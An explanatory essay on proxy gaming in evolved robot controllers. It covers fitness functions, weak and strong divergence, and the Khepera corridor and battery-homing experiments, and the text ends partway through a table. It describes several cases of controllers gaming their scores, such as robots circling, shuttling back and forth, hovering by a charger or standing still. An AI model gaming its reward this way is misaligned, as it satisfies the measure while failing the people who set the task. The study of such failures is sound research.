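# Proxy gaming under optimisation pressure in evolved robot controllers

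## How robot controllers are evolved and scored

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed robots, or parts of robots, by artificial selection instead of designing them by hand. Usually they breed only the controller, the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. They start with a set of random controllers, test and score each one, and fill the next generation with altered copies of the high scorers. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, trace the field to the early 1990s and groups at the University of Southern California, in Lausanne, at Sussex and at Italy's National Research Council.

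Wahde's course text *Evolutionary robotics* (2007) says that one of the main reasons to evolve robot controllers is that all but the simplest are very hard to design by hand. He adds that evolution can work with very little feedback, which helps because an engineer often knows what a robot should do but not how it should do it. Selection needs only a number at the end of each trial. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the method with horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. Similarly, the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each controller, and the computer breeds from the high scorers. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls, which is only a proxy for the good walk the designer wants.

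### One generation, step by step

A run begins with a population of genomes, each a string of numbers that are usually random. In much of the field, these numbers are the weights of an artificial neural network. The network multiplies each sensor reading by a weight, adds up the products that arrive at each unit, and passes the results along until the last units set the motor speeds. One early design for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled laboratory robot with eight infrared sensors, connected every sensor directly to two output units, one per wheel. Sixteen weights, and a few more for feedback between the outputs, determined how the robot responded to its sensors. Later networks are larger but still small. For example, the one in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) has 32 hidden neurons and 1,417 parameters.

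*Evolutionary Robotics: What, Why, and Where to* (Doncieux et al., 2015) explains that neural networks became the usual choice because they accept raw sensor input, issue low-level motor commands and can approximate almost any function, so they restrict the search very little. The choice of architecture is still unsettled, and *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for robots with evolved bodies. Wahde objects that networks are black boxes. Nobody can tell from sixteen or 1,417 weights whether a controller is doing the task or something else that scores as well, so somebody has to watch the robot or test it.

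Each genome then goes through a trial. The computer decodes it, places the robot in its environment, lets it run for a fixed time and calculates a score from what happened. Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, gives a recent example with all its numbers. The genome held 34 of them and controlled a simulated walking machine. The score was

F = 1.00D − 0.28E − 0.83I + 0.79R,

where D is displacement, E energy use, I instability and R recovery.

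To select parents, Saad Saoud used tournaments of three, in which the program drew three controllers at random and made the best one a parent. The top 5 per cent always survived. The program recombined two parents with a probability of 0.6, so that the offspring took some numbers from each, and mutated the offspring with a probability of 0.35 by adding a little random noise. A population of 64 over 90 generations made 5,760 trials, and Saad Saoud repeated the run thirty times for each of the three kinds of genome being compared.

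Selection depends only on the score from each trial. A controller that earns 1.6 by walking is therefore as likely to have offspring as one that earns 1.6 through some accident of the set-up.

A physical robot cannot run faster than real time, so thousands of trials take a long time. Silva and colleagues mention up to ten days of continuous evolution for the early Khepera work, and Doncieux and colleagues put the realistic limit at a few hundred trials because of time and wear. Most researchers therefore evolve controllers in simulation, then move the best ones to hardware. The difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the physical robot is called the reality gap.

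Doncieux and colleagues consider it well established that controllers evolved in simulation mostly fail on real robots. Wahde is more hopeful and describes a rubbish-clearing controller that worked almost as well on a Khepera robot as in a crude simulation, but suggests that the task was probably too simple to be much of a test. In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) offer one remedy, which is to randomly vary, from trial to trial, every feature of the simulator that has no counterpart in reality, so that no controller can benefit from relying on it. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small wheeled robots, still names the exploitation of simulator flaws as the risk of evolving controllers in simulation.

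### What the designer can measure

A person can watch and score each trial, as an observer did for one group's six-legged robot in 1992, but scoring thousands of trials requires instruments. Wahde points out that when a physical robot runs unattended, the scoring formula can use only quantities the robot itself can supply, such as sensor readings and motor speeds. Lehman (2019) notes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that adding overhead cameras or motion capture widens the choice but has drawbacks. A simulator can provide any position exactly, but the designer still has to decide which positions count.

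Between the wish and the number there are therefore three separate things, and a box-pushing task that Wahde reviews keeps them apart well. The intended behaviour, meaning what the designer wants the robot to do, judged independently of the score, is that the robot pushes a small box. The fitness function, first used by Lee and colleagues, adds up penalties over the trial:

e = Σ [α(1 − s) + β(1 − v) + γw].

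Here s is the average activation of the two front infrared sensors, v is the forward speed of the wheels, w is the difference in speed between the two wheels, and α, β and γ are weights. A lower total is better. The formula uses readings of infrared activation and wheel rotation.

Each reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the behaviour the designer wants. Activated front sensors stand for having the box in front of the robot, and turning wheels stand for the robot moving. But no term in the formula refers to a box, a wall also activates the front sensors, and wheels can turn while they slip. When Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues used this measure in an arena with walls, it did poorly, which they attributed to it rewarding robots that pushed against a wall with their wheels slipping. This is proxy gaming, which means scoring well on the proxy without producing the intended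 behaviour. Lehman calls it reward hacking.

Lee and colleagues had evolved successful box-pushing with the same formula, in 50 generations with a population of 100. The formula rewarded the wrong behaviour in Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper's arena, but the walls may not be the whole explanation, because Lee's group evolved program trees and Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper's group used a neural network.

Designers can try to score something closer to the outcome they want. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* counts only the time its robots spend on top of the food. It gives no bonus for signalling to a partner, because that would have made signalling part of the goal. Researchers have long disputed how much of the behaviour a scoring formula should prescribe. With any formula, though, one can still ask whether the robot did what its designer wanted, as long as someone can answer without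 using the score. If the formula is the only statement of what the designer wanted, no behaviour could count as gaming.

### Pressure and divergence

Optimisation pressure is how hard the search pushes the score up. In Saad Saoud's set-up, it would rise with more than 90 generations, a population larger than 64, or tournaments of ten instead of three. More pressure normally raises the score, but it may or may not improve the intended behaviour.

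In weak divergence, the score keeps rising while the intended behaviour stops improving or improves more slowly. In strong divergence, the intended behaviour gets worse as the score rises. The figures below are invented. They show two box-pushing runs with identical scores (rescaled so that higher is better) and how far the box moved in each.

| Generation | Score, both runs | Run A: box moved (cm) | Run B: box moved (cm) |
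|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 44 |
| 80 | 80 | 61 | 25 |
| 100 | 86 | 61 | 9 |

Score and behaviour improve together in both runs until generation 40. After that, the score rises another 31 points in both, so the runs can't be told apart by score. In run A, the distance the box travels increases by 9 cm and then levels off, which is weak divergence. Run B shows strong divergence, with the distance falling from 52 cm to 9 cm.

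"Improves more slowly" is the least well-defined part of these definitions. Points and centimetres have no common scale, so whether the behaviour improves more slowly than the score can depend on how the designer scaled the score. Whether the behaviour stops improving or gets worse does not depend on that scaling.

The two terms adapt a distinction that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, drew for the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish a benign case, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal among the top candidates but the goal keeps improving. These results describe the limit as selection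 on the measure tightens without end, and they depend on the statistics of the gap between measure and goal. A robot experiment stops after tens or hundreds of generations, so its results describe only the generations recorded, and run A might have ended up like run B by generation 200.

### Stuck searches, gamed scores and narrow tests

If an evolutionary run produces a robot that stands at a wall and spins its wheels, the robot may be gaming the score. But the search may also have got stuck before reaching a better solution, or the controller may work in the one arrangement of box and walls used during selection and fail in the arrangement where it is now being observed. People often confuse these explanations, which call for different remedies. *Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) divides the field's methods into those that change what counts as a good solution and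 those that help the search find one. Improving the search does not correct a flawed score, and may well lead to the loophole being found sooner.

A search is stuck when it reaches a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Silva and colleagues give the example of a maze where obstacles block the direct route to the goal and a robot is scored on how close it is to the goal. A robot can drive into a dead end right beside the goal. Any slight change of route takes it farther away and lowers its score, so selection keeps it there. The right behaviour still has the highest score under this formula, since a robot that reached the goal would beat the one in the dead end.

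Comparing the evolved controller with a reference solution helps distinguish a failed search from gaming. The reference is a controller known to do the task properly, scored by the same formula under the same conditions. If the reference scores higher, the search has missed something that selection would have kept. If the evolved controller scores higher without doing the task, the formula ranks the wrong behaviour first. Somebody must still look at what the evolved controller does, because it can outscore a clumsy hand-written reference by doing the task better. Even when the reference scores higher, some loophole might score higher still. Without a reference, a run that never produces the wanted behaviour is weak evidence of anything; Jakobi and colleagues conclude from such failures only that solutions of that type are hard to find.

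Evidence of gaming comes from post-evaluation, which tests a finished controller on a measure, or in conditions, that played no part in its selection. To detect gaming, the measure has to change. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved box-pushers under four fitness functions, then scored each controller on the three that had not been used to select it. The best results came from a function based on the box's actual displacement, with a deduction if the robot ended up far from the box, while the wheel-and-sensor formula did not do well.

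When a controller is fitted too closely to its test conditions, the conditions have to change, but the measure can stay the same. Miglino and colleagues gave a robot one point for each new floor square it visited. They tested each controller ten times from random starting positions because, Wahde explains, selection would soon have tuned the robot's path to a single starting position. Wahde also suggests scoring a controller by its worst trial instead of its average, so that excelling in one layout can't make up for failing in another. Saad Saoud kept some environments out of selection and tested the finished controllers there. This check can expose a controller that works only in familiar environments, but because it uses the same formula F, it could easily miss one that games F in every environment. Lehman observes that some evolutionary robotics work tests controllers only in the conditions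 used for training.

A controller that exploits a fault in the simulated physics is both fitted to its test conditions and scoring by a route nobody intended. The fitness formula may be sensible even though the simulator gives it false values, so Lehman, Clune and colleagues classify such cases separately from badly chosen fitness functions. The faults need not be programming errors. In an earlier study that Wahde summarises, Jakobi and co-workers found that simulated robots could exploit excessive simulated noise to earn good scores that the physical robots could not reproduce. The post-evaluation that reveals such problems is a trial on hardware, where further optimisation in simulation can even lower performance, a stage that some researchers call overdesign.

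Once a new measure confirms that the wall-pusher at generation 100 neglects the box, it counts as gaming, but whether it also counts as divergence depends on what happened earlier in the run. The robots may have pushed the box well at generation 40 and then lost the habit, as in run B. Or they may have found the wall at generation 5 and never moved a box, in which case there was no good behaviour to lose. To find out, researchers have to save controllers throughout the run, post-evaluate each one, and plot its behaviour alongside its score. They also have to repeat this over several runs, because by Doncieux and colleagues' rule a single occurrence proves only that something is possible. Such records are easily lost, because researchers usually respond to an exploited fitness function, in Lehman's account, by patching it and starting again, and they often don't report the failed version.

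## Nearness to walls and battery charge in the Khepera experiments

Exploited fitness functions often go unreported, so it helps to have several accounts of the same experiments. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada wrote several about two experiments they ran on the Khepera robot in Lausanne in the 1990s. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) is the main account. The first experiment scored wheel speed, straightness and nearness to walls. In the second, they dropped straightness from the score and gave the robot a battery that ran down. They ran every trial in both experiments on the physical robot, so no controller could exploit faulty simulated physics.

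### The corridor and its score

The first environment was a looped corridor inside a box of about 80 by 50 cm. The corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide, and the Khepera is 5.5 cm across. Each genome held the 20 weights and thresholds of the direct sensor-to-wheel network described earlier. Floreano and Mondada used a population of 80 and gave each controller 80 actions, each lasting about a third of a second. Between controllers, they spun the wheels at random for five seconds so that one controller's final position would not affect the next. A generation took about 40 minutes, so 100 generations would take nearly three days.

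They described what they wanted in two ways. In their first report, Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, set out to maximise "some sort of exploration measure" while avoiding obstacles. In the 1996 paper, the goal is to drive straight while avoiding obstacles. The formula was the same both times, and it fits the second description better:

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i).

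V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction, from 0 at rest to 1 at full speed. Δv is the difference between the wheels' signed speeds, from 0 when both turn at the same speed in the same direction to 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The variable i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, close to 0 when nothing is within about 4 or 5 cm and close to 1 right beside an object. The formula has no term for collisions, so i is its only measure of danger. The computer calculated Φ at every step and averaged it over the controller's life.

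The three factors are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. The values in the table are calculated from the formula for some idealised behaviours, not measured. The last column leaves out the straightness factor, which matters later.

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i) | V(1 − i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight at full speed in open space | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
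| Spinning in place at full speed, far from walls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pushing head-on against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still, far from walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curving, one wheel at full speed and one at 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Driving back and forth at full speed in open space | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the wheels stall against the wall instead of slipping, V and the score both fall to zero. In *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey of his own work, Floreano explains what would happen without each factor. Without V, a robot would earn the maximum score by standing still far from a wall, and without the straightness factor, it would do so by spinning fast. Without 1 − i, evolution would produce robots that drove straight at full speed until they hit something.

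The square root makes the straightness factor drop sharply for small differences in wheel speed. A difference of 0.1 reduces the score by 32 per cent, whereas a plain 1 − Δv would reduce it by 10 per cent.

Floreano and Mondada had not foreseen the need to penalise turning. *Evolution of neural control structures* reports that in preliminary runs they used V(1 − i), which had seemed the best indicator of the behaviour they wanted. The evolved robots drove in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space available. The researchers thought this very smart but not what they desired, so they added a penalty for turning and tried several versions before settling on the square root.

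The circling robots are a clear case of proxy gaming on physical hardware. The score rewarded fast wheels and low sensor readings, and the robots achieved both by driving in circles without getting anywhere. Mondada and Floreano give no scores or generation numbers for these runs, so it is unknown whether score and behaviour also diverged.

### What evolved in the corridor

With all three factors in place, the best controllers were close to optimal by about generation 50. They drove smoothly, went straight where the corridor allowed, never bumped into walls or corners, and completed full laps without turning back. Floreano and Mondada obtained the same result in many runs.

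The first report describes one run generation by generation. At the start, the best robots crept straight ahead at about 2 mm/s, though the Khepera could reach 80 mm/s, and most of the others rotated in place. Creeping could score at most 2/80, or 0.025, but spinning scored zero, so selection could favour the creeping robots. The three factors reached a balance around generation 50, and only speed increased in the remaining 50 generations.

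In a later review, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Floreano and Mondada (1998) put the best score at 0.3 and add that another 100 generations did not improve it. The corridor explains much of why the score looks low. A robot exactly in the middle has between 1.25 and 3.25 cm of free space on each side, well within sensor range, so i hardly ever reaches zero, and every corner reduces straightness. A score of 0.3 out of a theoretical 1 was therefore good driving.

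The robots also never reached full speed, although V rewards it. The 1996 paper puts their cruising speed at about three quarters of the maximum, Mondada and Floreano at about 70 per cent, and the first report at 48 mm/s, which is 60 per cent. All three accounts explain that the controller read its sensors only about every 300 milliseconds, so faster robots hit walls before their sensors had registered them. At the maximum of 80 mm/s, a robot covers 24 mm between readings, which is more than the gap between robot and wall in the narrower passages. Extra speed would have raised V but lowered the overall score, so in this respect the score favoured safe driving.

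The Khepera is round and its wheels turn equally well both ways, so the formula has two equal maxima, one for each direction of travel. But six of the eight sensors are on one side and two on the other. In all the runs, the robots that travelled towards the side with two sensors disappeared early, because they got stuck in corners they could not detect. A poorly sensed wall produces a low i, so the danger term should have penalised these robots only lightly. Floreano attributes their elimination to the first factor, the speed term, which fell close to zero once a robot was stuck.

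Floreano and Mondada checked these controllers in several ways that played no part in selection. A laser device tracked the robot's position, and the plotted paths confirm the laps. They also tested the best controllers under different lighting, among objects of different shape, colour and texture, and on other Kheperas whose sensors responded slightly differently. The robots still drove without touching anything. For comparison, they used a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple hand-designed controller in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other. It drove well but got trapped when sensors on both sides were equally active, as happens in a corner. The evolved controllers did not, because feedback connections between their outputs broke the tie.

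Whether the corridor run shows any divergence is less clear, because the answer depends on the intended behaviour. If the robot was meant to drive straight without touching anything, its behaviour had little room to improve after generation 50 while the score kept rising, which is a harmless form of weak divergence. If it was meant to explore, score and behaviour presumably kept improving together, because a faster robot would cover more ground, but nobody measured ground covered during the run.

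### What wheel speed and proximity leave out

Much of what follows is inference from the formula, since the corridor experiment itself produced good driving.

The first omission is displacement, because V measures only how fast the wheels turn. The robots stuck in corners scored near zero, which suggests that their wheels stalled. On a slippery floor the wheels might have kept turning, and a robot wedged where neither rear sensor could detect the wall would then have had a high V and a low i. This would repeat the wheel-slipping fault of the box-pushing arena. The proximity readings have a similar weakness, because they depend on how well the surface reflects infrared light. A wall that reflected it poorly would look like open space.

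The formula also doesn't measure progress. As the last row of the table shows, a robot that shuttles back and forth scores as high as one that goes somewhere. There is evidence of robots evolving to do this, though from simulation. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) evolved obstacle avoidance on a simulated Khepera with a formula similar to the corridor one, |V|(1 − √Δv). They left out the proximity term and instead ended the trial whenever the robot hit an obstacle. They compared ordinary networks, which set the two motor speeds, with "symbolic" ones, which chose at each step between going forward, going backward, turning left and turning right. Half of the runs with symbolic networks produced robots that switched rapidly between forward and backward at full speed, which kept their score perfect without ever bringing them to an obstacle.

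Godzik and colleagues blame the simulator, which had no inertia, so reversing carried no penalty. They fixed this by adding to the score only when the robot moved forward. The formula also contributed, because V counts speed in either direction. A real Khepera that reversed constantly would waste time at low speed, but one that reversed every few seconds would lose little. In the corridor, the sparse rear sensors probably kept this behaviour from evolving, since a robot shuttling back and forth would spend half its time driving towards its nearly blind side.

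Symbolic network controllers evolved the trick even without hidden neurons, while ordinary networks evolved it only with more than 20 hidden neurons and a much wider range of weights, for example −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1. The formula had the same flaw for both kinds of network, so the absence of the trick in the twenty-neuron runs was no evidence that the formula was sound.

The formula does not include exploration, the goal in the first report. Floreano explains that a robot with only its own sensors cannot tell whether it has been somewhere before, and that an external positioning system would defeat the purpose if the robot is meant to explore unknown places. By rough figures, the trials were also too short to include a whole lap. At 60 mm/s, 80 actions of 330 milliseconds cover about 1.6 metres, while the loop, treated as a rectangle, is roughly 2.2 metres long. The robots made laps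 because they drove straight in a corridor that formed a closed loop. In an open room, a robot could have earned the same score by driving up and down one stretch of floor.

The same formula can also produce visibly different behaviour. In their 1998 review, Floreano and Mondada describe corridor runs with networks whose connections changed during the robot's life. Some of these robots steered around walls as before, while others followed them. One of the best backed up until it found a wall, placed the wall on its right and drove on at a distance of 2 cm, with frequent small turns towards it. It stayed near the wall even though the formula penalises nearness. The robot went smoothly round the corridor, so this was not gaming, but an observer could not have told from the score alone whether a robot avoided walls or followed them.

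### A battery that limits life

For the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada moved the robot to a plain arena of 40 by 45 cm and returned to the simpler formula, V(1 − i). They put a tower of small lamps in one corner and painted the floor beneath it black, out to a radius of about 8 cm, to represent a battery charger. They added two light sensors, a sensor under the robot that distinguished black floor from grey, and a reading of the battery level. They also added five hidden neurons with feedback connections to the network, which raised the genome to 102 numbers.

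The battery was simulated in software. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and touching the black floor refilled it at once. The robot's real battery lasts about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge, so with real charging the run would have taken about six years instead of ten days. Each controller began with a full battery. Its life ended when the battery was empty, or after 150 steps if it kept recharging.

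Charge itself earned nothing, unlike in formulas that include energy use as a term. It only determined how long the robot could go on collecting points. Steps on the black floor did not count, and the computer divided the total by 150 however long the robot had lived:

F = (1/150) Σ V(1 − i), summed over the steps spent off the charger.

The authors saw the obvious shortcut in advance. With straightness gone from the formula, a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in place far from the walls. Such a robot earns at most 1 point per step and never recharges, so it lives for 50 steps:

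F ≤ (50 × 1)/150 ≈ 0.33.

A robot that stays on the charger lasts all 150 steps but scores zero, because F = (150 × 0)/150 = 0. Floreano and Mondada later noticed that they had hardly needed the rule that gave no fitness on the charger, because the charger was so small and so close to the walls that V(1 − i) was almost always near zero there.

They estimated the best achievable score at 0.7 points per step, based on the highest feasible speed and the layout of the arena. A robot can live 150 steps with two well-timed recharges, which would give it 105 points at that rate. Spinning earns at most 50 points, so a robot that lives 150 steps needs to average only a little more than a third of a point per step to beat a perfect spinner.

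Robots could still take the shortcut of spinning, but homing scored higher, by a margin that depended on the battery life and maximum lifespan the designers had chosen. With a battery that lasts 50 steps and a maximum life of L steps, spinning earns at most 50/L. If homing can score 0.7 whatever the value of L, spinning loses its advantage only when L is greater than about 71. With a maximum life of 60 steps, spinning could have earned up to 0.83, and the same fitness formula in the same arena might well have produced spinning robots.

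Even at 150 steps, a search could have got stuck in a local optimum, with a population of good spinners. Suppose a wandering robot collects 0.5 points per step (an invented figure). Without recharging, it collects 25 points and scores 0.17. If it happens to cross the charger at step 40, it lives for 90 steps and scores 0.30, still less than a perfect spinner. It reaches 0.43 only if it recharges again at step 80. A lucky first visit to the charger might therefore not have been enough to displace the spinners.

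### What evolved in the arena

In the reported run, the average and best scores rose steadily over 240 generations with a population of 100. The best robots also lived longer, and Mondada and Floreano say that they reached the lifespan cap after 150 generations. In the last 90 generations, the robots spent less and less of their time on the charger.

Floreano and Mondada then studied the best controller of the last generation and found that it drove the robot at nearly full speed in long, almost straight lines and turned sharply at the walls. The robot returned to the charger with about 10 per cent of its charge left, enough for about five more steps, then turned round and left at once. Later accounts give a smaller margin, which the 1998 review puts at two or three steps. Mondada and Floreano estimate that the robot spent about 90 per cent of its time away from the charger. Over a full life,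 that leaves 135 scoring steps, and an average of 0.37 points per step would be enough to match a perfect spinner's score.

The robot's returns to the charger depended on its battery charge and were not just chance results of driving fast in a small arena. From four positions equally far from the charger, it avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty. With the lamps off, it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, apparently searching for the light. The researchers inferred that it began to steer for the charger at about a third of full charge. The formula did not specify where the charger was, when to go there or how to find it.

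In testing, the robot missed the charger on its first approach from a few starting positions and headings, usually by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 cm. It could still reach the charger from those places if it was already moving when it got to them, because the controller's feedback connections made its actions depend on what it had just done. Floreano and Mondada suspect that evolution had not finished, since the score was still rising when they stopped the run.

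Obstacles caused more serious trouble. When the arena contained small round obstacles from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. When the obstacles were added only after homing had evolved, then after almost 1,000 hours of running the best robots reached the charger from very few starting positions. The researchers thought this raised a serious question about how well the method would scale to harsher environments.

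In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano tested the robot's dependence on the light by moving the lamps to another corner and leaving the charger where it was. The robot drove to the lamps and searched around them until its battery was empty. Light had always marked the charger during selection, and the controller had come to depend on that. About 20 more generations with the lamps in the new place restored the old performance.

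None of these failures is proxy gaming. A robot that misses the charger or runs out of charge beside the wrong lamps also loses points, so the formula ranked it correctly. The near misses suggest that the search was unfinished, and the tests with moved lamps showed that the controller was fitted too closely to one arrangement of the arena. The obstacle runs show that the search had trouble with a harder problem, though without a reference controller one can't say what score was possible.

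The arena run offers some encouraging evidence that the score and the intended behaviour did not diverge, but it is thinly documented. Lifespan rose along with the score, as expected if the robots were getting better at homing, but it is not an independent measure because a robot that lives longer has more steps in which to earn points. The detailed tests cover only the final controller. Floreano and Mondada did repeat the experiment from different starting weights and reached comparable performance in 150 generations.

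The battery may explain why the circling seen in the preliminary runs stopped, since the formula, V(1 − i), was the same. A limited life cuts the value of circling to a third, which supports this explanation. But the arena, the sensors and the network had changed too, and Floreano and Mondada do not describe a run in the new arena without the battery, the comparison needed to separate these causes.

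### Fitness as a loose survival criterion

Floreano and Mondada argue from the contrast between their experiments that a detailed fitness function makes the robot's behaviour depend on the experimenter's choices, and that even for a simple task it takes effort and trial runs to get right. They prefer to treat fitness as a general criterion of survival and let the robot's interaction with its surroundings turn it into specific demands. Mondada and Floreano go further and call the problem of designing fitness functions "often ill posed". In their view, the function should describe only the final useful thing the robot does for its user, not how to do it or how to stay alive meanwhile.

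The argument for using fewer terms has some force. Each term that prescribes how a robot should act can be satisfied in an unintended way, so fewer terms mean fewer proxies to game. For example, if no term specifies straight driving, a robot that curves has not departed from the specification. The arena robots also did more than the corridor robots, even though their formula was shorter.

But shortening the fitness formula does not reduce what the researcher wants from the robot. In the preliminary runs, Mondada and Floreano specified less than in the final version, and the robots drove in circles. They knew at once that this was wrong, because the formula had never fully described the behaviour they wanted. The shorter version left more room for the two to differ. A loose criterion reduces divergence by definition only for someone who will accept whatever evolves. A researcher curious about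 what an environment will produce can do that, but someone who needs the floor covered can't.

In their 1996 paper, Floreano and Mondada suggest dropping the fitness function and reproducing the robots that live longest. In their arena and under their rules, a robot parked on the charger would live for the full 150 steps, as long as the best homing robot, so selection would not favour either one. Parking is also much easier to evolve, since the robot only needs to find the charger once and stop. They did not report such a run, so this is a prediction from the rules. It suggests that homing depended on both the fitness formula, V(1 − i), which rewarded the robot for leaving the charger, and the battery, which made it return to recharge.

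The designers had partly built into the setup what they took out of the fitness formula. They chose the length of a battery charge, the cap on life, the rule against scoring on the charger, the black floor and the sensor that detected it, and the lamp that marked the spot. Floreano says openly that the method is to enrich the environment instead of describing the behaviour in the fitness function. This can work well, but these choices can be wrong in the same way as a term in a formula, and the cap of 60 steps would have been such a mistake.

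In a third experiment, Mondada and Floreano tried a still shorter formula. They gave the Khepera a gripper and scored only the number of balls it gripped, using a light barrier inside the gripper to detect each grip. The robots got better at gripping over the generations, and after the experimenters removed half of the ten balls, performance dropped and then recovered. This score is closer to an outcome than wheel speed is, but the robot dropped each ball back into the arena after gripping it. Counting grips was fine for testing whether gripping could evolve, but it would be a doubtful proxy for clearing the arena.

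### Gradual recharging and a hidden charger

Godzik and colleagues repeated the homing task in simulation and made it harder. A full battery lasted 285 steps, and refilling it took 100 steps on the charger instead of a single touch. The robot had no sensor for the charger's floor, so it could find the charger only by the light, and the charger moved to a random position for each of the ten trials in an evaluation. The score increased with forward speed whenever the robot was off the charger. They describe the target behaviour as exploration combined with energy management, and the robots can be judged against that description.

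The experiments compared four kinds of controller over ten runs each. Two were direct controllers, one setting motor speeds and the other choosing between simple moves. The other two were supervisors, networks that chose at each step between behaviours evolved beforehand, including obstacle avoidance, light following, stopping and sweeping the area. One supervisor's behaviours were built from motor-speed networks and the other's from symbolic networks.

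The symbolic supervisors did best, with an average top score of 6,442. They drove around until their energy was dangerously low, headed for the light and stayed on the charger until the battery was full. The direct motor-speed controllers averaged 6,044, with a best run of 6,354. Yet most of them seemed to just stay close to the charger and drift onto it at random.

Judged by Godzik and colleagues' description of the task, those robots were gaming the score. They managed their energy to some extent but did not explore, and the motor-speed version still earned 94 per cent of what the symbolic supervisors earned. A reader of the score table would see a slightly weaker controller and could not tell that it was doing only half the job. Godzik and colleagues don't report how many controllers hovered or how much ground they covered, and they don't trace the behaviour through the generations, so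 their results are evidence of gaming but not for or against divergence.

The supervisors never used the area-sweeping behaviour available to them, although it had been evolved specifically to visit as many squares as possible. They relied mostly on obstacle avoidance, because it was faster and the score rewarded speed. If they covered more of the arena than the hovering robots, that was a by-product of driving fast in open space. Godzik and colleagues had evolved the "stop" behaviour to minimise the speed of the robot's centre, and every version made the robot spin rapidly in place.

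They then tested the finished controllers under changed conditions, using the same score. None could reach the charger when an obstacle stood in the way, although controllers evolved with obstacles from the start did nearly as well as before. That result is better than the Khepera's, but it came from a simulation with a different set-up.

In an arena three times as large, the direct motor-speed controllers lost only a few per cent of their score, while the symbolic supervisors lost about 12.5 per cent and the other supervisors more than 20. Godzik and colleagues explain that arena size barely affects robots that stay near the charger, while those that roam fail to turn back in time. Because this robustness test changed the conditions but kept the same measure, the robots that stayed near the charger ranked first and lost almost nothing for neglecting exploration.

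Slower recharging had the opposite effect, because brief random visits no longer delivered enough energy when a full charge took twice as long. None of the direct motor-speed controllers survived beyond one trial, and the direct symbolic ones did so only about half the time. The symbolic supervisors kept the robot on the charger until the battery was full.

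## Energy saving as part of the score

In Floreano and Mondada's arena, battery charge limited a robot's life but did not add to its score. Other designers have included energy use in the fitness function, either because they want a robot that uses little energy or because they need some way to rank controllers that all fail at the task. In one simulated experiment that did this, a third of the runs ended with robots that barely moved or with one robot occupying the only charger. In another, robots did the task about as well as a control group while using roughly half the energy.

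### Five robots and one charger

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, placed five identical simulated robots in an arena measuring 3 metres by 3 metres. A charging station in the middle had room for one robot. They wanted the robots to find the station and take turns, so that all five stayed alive. Every robot ran the same neural network, whose inputs were the distances to nearby walls and robots, the distance to the station if it was within a metre, the robot's energy level and whether the robot was charging.

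Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy. It used 5 units per second with its motors off and 10 at full speed, and consumption rose linearly in between. The station supplied 100 units per second, but only to a robot that stopped inside it. A trial lasted 250 seconds. Even a motionless robot would run out of energy after 200 seconds, so no robot could last the whole trial without recharging.

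The fitness function was

F = 0.9 × (survivors / 5) + 0.1 × (average energy / 1,000).

Survivors are the robots still alive at the end. The average energy covers all five robots over the whole trial, and dead robots count as zero. In practice the best possible score is about 0.98.

The energy term was there to get the search started. Gomes and colleagues estimated that only about 1 per cent of random controllers had even one survivor in any of their ten trials, or about two controllers in a starting population of 200. If the formula counted only survival, the rest would all score zero and selection would have no basis for choosing among them. The energy term gives them slightly different scores.

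Gomes and colleagues ran this search thirty times, for 400 generations each. Ten runs came close to the maximum score. Another ten never scored much higher than the starting population, and none of them produced a controller that consistently kept even one robot alive. In these failed runs, some swarms moved slowly in small circles until one robot detected the station, drove to it and stayed there to the end, while the other four ran out of energy. In other swarms, all five robots stood almost still from the start until their batteries were empty.

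### Why slowing down raises the score

A robot that never finds the charger and uses p units of energy per second lasts 1,000/p seconds and averages 500 units over that time. Its average energy over a 250-second trial is therefore 500 × (1,000/p) / 250, or 2,000/p, and a swarm of such robots scores 0.2/p. The table applies this to four speeds, using the robots' top speed of 12 cm/s and ignoring collisions.

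| Speed | Energy use (units/s) | Life (s) | Distance driven (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 100 | 12.0 | 0.020 |
| Half | 7.5 | 133 | 8.0 | 0.027 |
| One tenth | 5.5 | 182 | 2.2 | 0.036 |
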